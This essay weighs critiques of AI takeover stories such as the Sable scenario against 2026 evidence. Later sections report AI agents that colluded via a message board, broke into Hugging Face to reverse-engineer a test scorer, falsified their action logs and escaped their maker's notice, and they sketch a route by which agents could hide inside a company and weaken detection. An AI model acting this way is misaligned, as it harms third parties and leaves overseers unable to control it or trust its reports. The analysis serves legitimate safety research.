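AI in Context concludes that dangerous scenarios don't necessarily need major breakthroughs in AI design. The retelling supports this and shows that the plot as a whole doesn't depend on parallel scaling, which helps Yudkowsky and Soares answer Alexander. But the published list of changes mostly concerns how Sable thinks and escapes. None of the changes gives Sable a different way to gain power after it escapes, so the retelling doesn't show that the story could work without the pandemic.

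Alexander also complains that the story is too dramatic. He thinks it is still written to answer critics from 2005, who said that nobody would be foolish enough to connect an AI to the internet or let it run factories. Sable therefore has to gain power by hacking and causing a pandemic. In *AI 2027*, people hand power to AI because it makes economic sense. He is right that each twist gives readers another reason to disbelieve the story. If AIs would receive that much power anyway, a duller story would be better evidence of what they could do.

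### A company and a world that don't react

Kraus objects that the world around Sable doesn't adapt as AI advances. There are still no meaningful AI regulations by the time Sable could solve the Riemann hypothesis. Its makers do no real safety testing, and hundreds of companies adopt it just as uncritically. Intelligence agencies that detect its cyberattacks blame human hackers. The plague lasts for years, and nobody ever suspects an AI. Kraus finds these assumptions unrealistic today and seriously implausible for a future with such advanced AI. He also says people could strengthen every obstacle that Sable overcomes. They could investigate when a model starts to reason in a language they can't interpret, guard its weights (the numbers that make up the model) more closely, and tighten security at biological laboratories.

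His remark about safety testing is too strong. According to passages that AI in Context quotes, Galvanic was diligent in training its AIs not to escape and had checked half a dozen techniques on earlier models. But those checks don't show that the techniques would work on Sable, so he has a point about the final system.

*Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* gives part of the authors' answer. They expect real companies to make more blunders than Galvanic, and sooner. Even if three responsible companies hold back, a fourth may go ahead. But they call the carelessness of Galvanic, and of humanity in general, "one of the weakest points in the story". They mean that this is where people could have prevented the disaster, by shutting Sable down at the first warnings instead of trying cleverer and cleverer fixes until the warnings stopped. This makes the story a good argument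 for stopping early. It also means the ending depends on a human decision, which a reader may reasonably expect to go either way.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss better defences in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* Governments could make DNA laboratories check what they synthesise, and companies could harden their computer networks. They think these measures would give a little more security, but that a rogue superintelligence would find a way around them. It might found a religion, buy robots to build a secret laboratory, or do something that people today can't foresee.

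The first two channels are new methods that a critic can examine, whereas the third repeats the general argument. The reply also concerns a superintelligence, but Sable isn't one for most of the story, which keeps it relatively unintelligent for as long as possible. A defence that a superintelligence could easily get around might still stop Sable while it is stealing its own weights or looking for a laboratory. Kraus's objection is therefore strongest against the middle of the story, where Sable still has to get past people.

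### Could the AI do its research in time?

The journalist Timothy Lee disputes the link between intelligence and power in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. He accepts that AI may surpass human intelligence, and that its makers won't be able to design it to follow instructions predictably. But he sees a tension in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In Part I, they argue that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution. Yet their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design new forms of life. Lee thinks that organisms, battles and elections are all too complex for anyone to predict fully, so even a cleverer agent would have to run experiments, which take time.

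One reader of Understanding AI replied by quoting the writer Gwern, who argues that systems that are hard to predict can still be easy to steer. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is chaotic, but fast and fairly simple controllers keep it in place. An agent that can act quickly or forcefully doesn't need to predict as accurately. This is a useful correction to Lee, but the controllers have instruments inside the reactor and magnets that act on the gas. A hidden AI that wants to steer an election or design an organism has to obtain equivalent equipment first.

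On this point the Sable story is a better reply to Lee than the argument it illustrates. Sable has years to master biology rather than a week, and it has access to laboratories and eventually the help of people desperate for a cure. A reader who agrees with Lee about experiments can reject the one-week guess and still find the slower story possible.

Lee also argues that people would have other AIs to help them against a rogue one, just as a person playing chess against a computer can run a copy of the same program and follow its advice. He expects rival companies to match any leading AI within months, so he thinks the question is whether the best AI will be dramatically smarter than people advised by the second-best one. In the story, Sable sabotages the competition, so its victory also depends on that sabotage succeeding. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't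 know how to keep the other AIs on their side either. One of Lee's readers thought people could switch to a competing model whenever one misbehaved. This works only if the models don't all have the same fault, and Part I gives a reason to fear that they would, since engineers train them in similar ways.

### Could anything count against the book?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, open *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) by saying that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of a theory that data could refute. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI makers train their systems to act friendly, so the friendliness reveals little about an AI's motives. Barnett and his co-authors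 compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be poisoned, but there is no reason to think so without specific evidence.

They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, or how easily engineers could make them behave well, and then claimed that their theory had always allowed for this. If true, this is a good reason to trust the theory less, but the essay doesn't quote any of the earlier predictions.

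One commenter on Barnett and colleagues' Effective Altruism Forum essay replied that logical and structural arguments also count as evidence, and that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a future AI might think of it too. The commenter added that when researchers produce bad behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. This is a fair defence of reasoning about systems that don't exist yet, but the premises of that reasoning are still claims about how training works, and experiments can provide evidence for or against them.

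In fact, Yudkowsky and Soares do appeal to observations. The essay quotes a list from their online resources that includes blackmail by an AI in a test, cheating on programming tasks, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. They write that these cases "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". Suppose that theory gave a 90 percent chance of such misbehaviour, and the rival theory, that AIs are easy to make nice, gave 30 percent. The misbehaviour then triples the odds in favour of alien drives. If the AIs had behaved well, the odds would have fallen to a seventh of what they were, because

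(1 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.14.

If the figures are 30 and 10 percent instead, misbehaviour still triples the odds, while good behaviour lowers them by only about a fifth. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore treat good behaviour as weak evidence, but only if their theory didn't confidently predict misbehaviour.

Barnett and his co-authors respond that everything on the list is human behaviour, not alien. But people have done almost every harmful thing a chatbot could do, so their alternative theory of "human drives" would also fit nearly any result, which is the same weakness they find in the book. Another commenter noted that an AI could be dangerous without alien preferences, since a selfish superintelligent human could be dangerous too.

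No single detail of the Sable story can refute the book, because the book disclaims all of them in advance. That is reasonable for an existence proof, but it means the evidence has to be tested against Part I instead. The book would be most plainly refuted if someone built a superintelligence with roughly today's techniques and everyone survived. But if the book is right, nobody would be left to record the result of that test, so useful evidence has to come from weaker systems.

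| Claim in the book | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training doesn't give an AI the goals its makers intend | Researchers predict in advance how new models will act when deception would pay, and are right over several generations |
| Methods that work on weak AIs will fail on the first one that could win | AIs gradually become better able to resist control, and the same methods keep working |
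| People can't tell good solutions to alignment from bad ones | Reviewers reliably find serious flaws that others have hidden in proposed solutions |
| Superior intelligence brings decisive power | AIs that far surpass scientists keep failing to gain resources from prepared defenders in realistic exercises |

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply to the first two results that the AIs were only pretending, or that no test on a weak system resembles the moment when a strong one could win. Researchers could partly address the first reply by examining what happens inside a model as well as what it does. The second is harder to address, because an AI that people can test safely is by definition one that can't yet kill them. But if a long run of successes wouldn't lower Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence at all, Barnett and his co-authors would be right to call the theory unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and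 Soares could answer that charge by stating in advance how much each result would change their confidence.

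## Which steps of these stories have been tested by experiments and events?

People can't safely test an AI that could defeat them, but they can study weaker ones. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems had broken into computer networks, worked together without permission and changed strangers' minds. AlphaFold 2 had already removed one old objection to the nanotechnology story. A success of this kind is an existence proof of one step under the conditions in which it happened, which are often much easier than those in a takeover story.

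### Breaking into a network

In most takeover stories, the AI breaks into computers at some point. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to measure this ability. Taking full control of the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

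An attack this long requires high reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 3 times in 10 would have to succeed at each step with probability

0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963.

The model would need a 98.4% success rate per step to finish 6 times in 10, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double how often it finishes. AISI reported in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that a newer version of the same model finished 6 times in 10. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, finished 3 times in 10.

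AISI has a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but by May the newer version had done so in 3 of 10 attempts, so the April failure did not show a limit on what AI could do. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both new models exceeded that trend.

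These networks were small and had no defenders. The testers told the model to attack, gave it access to the network at the start, and didn't penalise it for setting off alarms. The results show that an AI can carry out a long attack on an undefended network without human guidance. AISI says they don't show how well such abilities would work against well-defended systems.

Resistance would also change what a 30 percent success rate is worth. If failures cost nothing and attempts are independent, an attacker with three attempts has a chance of

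1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

of succeeding at least once. If the first failure leads the defenders to lock the attacker out, the chance stays at 0.30.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened. Two of them work at METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

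The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some of those with impossible tasks noticed the others and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

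The agents made this large attack on a real company because of an ordinary wish to pass a test and a false belief about how it was scored. According to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they had found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't included that check.

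The event is good evidence about whether many copies of an AI would cooperate, which critics have doubted. Holden Karnofsky's story and the video version of Sable both depend on such cooperation, and titotal doubted that a million superintelligences would manage it. In July, one agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the group. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them joined in. The agents also sometimes came into conflict. In the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader pointed out one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

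About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one model, and they were all trying to pass the same kind of test. So the event shows that hundreds of similar agents can cooperate without being told to. It is much weaker evidence that AIs from rival companies would side with each other against people, as Karnofsky's reply about competing systems requires.

In takeover stories, the AI also has to stay hidden. At least 96 of the records contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The ones investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer. Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Even so, OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face cut off the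 agents' access on 13 July, but OpenAI says they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems over the following six days. Hundreds of agents can therefore escape their maker's notice for days without trying very hard, but in a story like Sable's they would have to do so for years while people look for them.

The test conditions made the break-in more likely. The agents were asked to hack, many of them were given impossible tasks, and OpenAI's usual filters on hacking requests were switched off. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the main model was a research prototype the company never intended to release. One LessWrong reader thought the share of impossible tasks was reason enough to retire ExploitGym. The break-in still happened, but these facts matter when estimating how often such things will happen.

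Readers also criticised the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential information, and the investigators had agreed with the company to answer only seven questions. The investigators couldn't run the main model. There was too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had supplied about 5 percent of the agents. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. One reader concluded that nobody should call the report independent. These limits are a good reason for caution in drawing conclusions about the agents' motives, but there is little reason to doubt that the break-in happened, since OpenAI and Hugging Face both say it did.

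### Persuading strangers

An AI without a body needs people to do things for it, at least at first. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about something unrelated.

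| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

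No individual in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI was on average. But the AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing when a partner made things up.

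The fourth experiment used a small amount of real money, a £1 bonus that people could give in whole or in part to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, usually ten months after a conversation about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

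These experiments show that an AI can be better than experts at changing the opinions of strangers who have agreed to a text conversation. They also fit José Luis Ricón's suspicion that irresistible persuasion doesn't exist, because the AI won by saying more, faster. In Yudkowsky's 2022 story, somebody has to mix unknown proteins for a client they have never met, but nobody in these experiments had to take a personal risk, break a rule or keep a secret. An AI could bribe its helpers or choose unusually trusting ones, but these experiments didn't test those methods.

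### Helping beginners in a laboratory

Many stories include a deadly organism that somebody has to make. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots make such work easier for beginners. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, working with a harmless virus. The researchers randomly gave half of them access to the internet and the leading chatbots of the time, without safety filters, and the other half access to only the internet.

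The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference isn't statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without chatbots and 40 percent with them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with chatbots to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with chatbots more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by about three quarters.

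Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and got further through most of the procedures. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

AISI has reported larger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts who used AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those who had only the internet. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because someone can write a good plan and still fail to carry it out in the lab. Hong and his colleagues also warn against using their trial to estimate the worst that newer models could do.

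The trial is an existence proof that beginners can complete the core tasks, which its main comparison can hide. Nine did so, five of them without AI help, and the open question was how much AI raises beginners' chances. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain the materials themselves, and worked on separate tasks that they never had to join into one project.

In Joshua Clymer's story the AI designs a new kind of organism, and in another, the AI Sable eventually has skilled people to help it. A trial in which beginners worked with a known, harmless virus doesn't test whether an AI could design something that would kill most of humanity. Researchers can't test that directly without creating the danger they want to measure, so evidence for this step will probably remain indirect.

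### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to find one, in effect looking for an existence proof of extinction.

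They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate). They couldn't show that AI would definitely be able to cause extinction in any of these ways, but they couldn't rule it out.

Nuclear war looked the least likely to kill everyone, because people are so numerous and live in so many places. Disease has a similar problem. Even one that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave

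8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

alive, and an AI would have to find those who had isolated themselves. Geoengineering could in principle leave survivors nowhere to live. But an AI would need industry to produce enormous quantities of gases that trap heat far more strongly than carbon dioxide, and people would have to fail to stop it.

The researchers concluded that an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause human extinction. It would have to have that goal, control important physical systems through computers, persuade or deceive people into helping while avoiding detection, and keep itself running after people were gone.

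RAND's result is weak evidence against the capability claim, because "conclusively" is a very high standard that a scenario could fail to meet even if it had a good chance of working. Extinction is also harder to achieve than takeover. An AI that controlled every government but left a billion people alive would have taken over, but this would not refute RAND's hypothesis.

The list of four requirements is more useful. The persuasion experiments and the July break-in provide evidence about parts of the third requirement. AISI's tests are somewhat relevant to the second, although taking over a simulated network falls far short of controlling a country's power stations or weapons. Nothing described here provides comparable evidence about the fourth.

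### Running the world without people

The fourth requirement is to keep the power on and replace worn-out machines and processors without human workers, a problem that AI Impacts raised. Success at hacking is very weak evidence that an AI could do this, because a program can take control of a factory's computers in minutes and still be unable to replace a broken pump.

Researchers could safely test a small part of the problem by having an AI run one isolated power plant for a year, with robots doing all the maintenance and making most of the spare parts. Success would show that one piece of the supply chain can run without people for that long, though the test would not cover chip factories. If it failed, the reasons would help show which other machines the AI would need.

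Some routes don't need this step early. In *AI 2027*, people build the robots and factories. An AI could also rule over people and rely on their work indefinitely. Its makers' cooperation would then be part of the route, so evidence about how much authority companies and governments give AI would matter more than evidence about robots.

### From separate steps to a route

Successes at separate steps don't show that an AI could complete a whole takeover. Each success also came with an advantage that a takeover would lack. AISI's network had no defenders, the people in the persuasion study had agreed to talk, and the laboratory supplied its own materials.

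Small losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose an AI can complete each of four independent steps with probability 0.6 when nobody resists. It then completes all four with probability

0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13.

If resistance halves its chance at every step, the probability of completing all four falls to

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008,

which is one sixteenth as much. The steps can also get in each other's way. The July agents cooperated by exchanging tens of thousands of messages, which later became the investigators' main evidence. An AI that wanted to avoid leaving such a trail might have to cooperate less.

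The break-in combined several steps outside a simulation. The agents found each other, divided up the work, attacked a company that hadn't agreed to a test, and interfered with their own records. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, compared the break-in with the cheating by single agents that researchers knew about six months earlier, and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

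She also described how the rest might happen. Agents could set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They could then recruit newer models as the company develops them. As the company delegates more of its work, the agents could gain control of it, and by then governments and armies might depend on its systems. Cotra thought AI agents would probably be able to take the first of these steps within six months. One commenter at first thought she meant that a full takeover might happen that soon.

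Her route avoids some of the hardest steps in other stories, because it doesn't need nanotechnology or a virus, and people keep the power stations running while the agents gain control. But her 50 percent describes how far the agents' behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not the share of steps completed or the probability of takeover. The July agents completed something like an early version of the first step. The later steps, including control of a company and then of armed forces, are still conjecture.

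The July agents also lost much of what they had gained once people noticed them. Hugging Face shut them out, and OpenAI deactivated the main model, encrypted it and restricted its own researchers' access. Cotra responds that these agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, and that later ones might try harder. If so, the most informative test would have agents try to stay hidden inside a realistic copy of an AI company while a well-equipped team searches for them.
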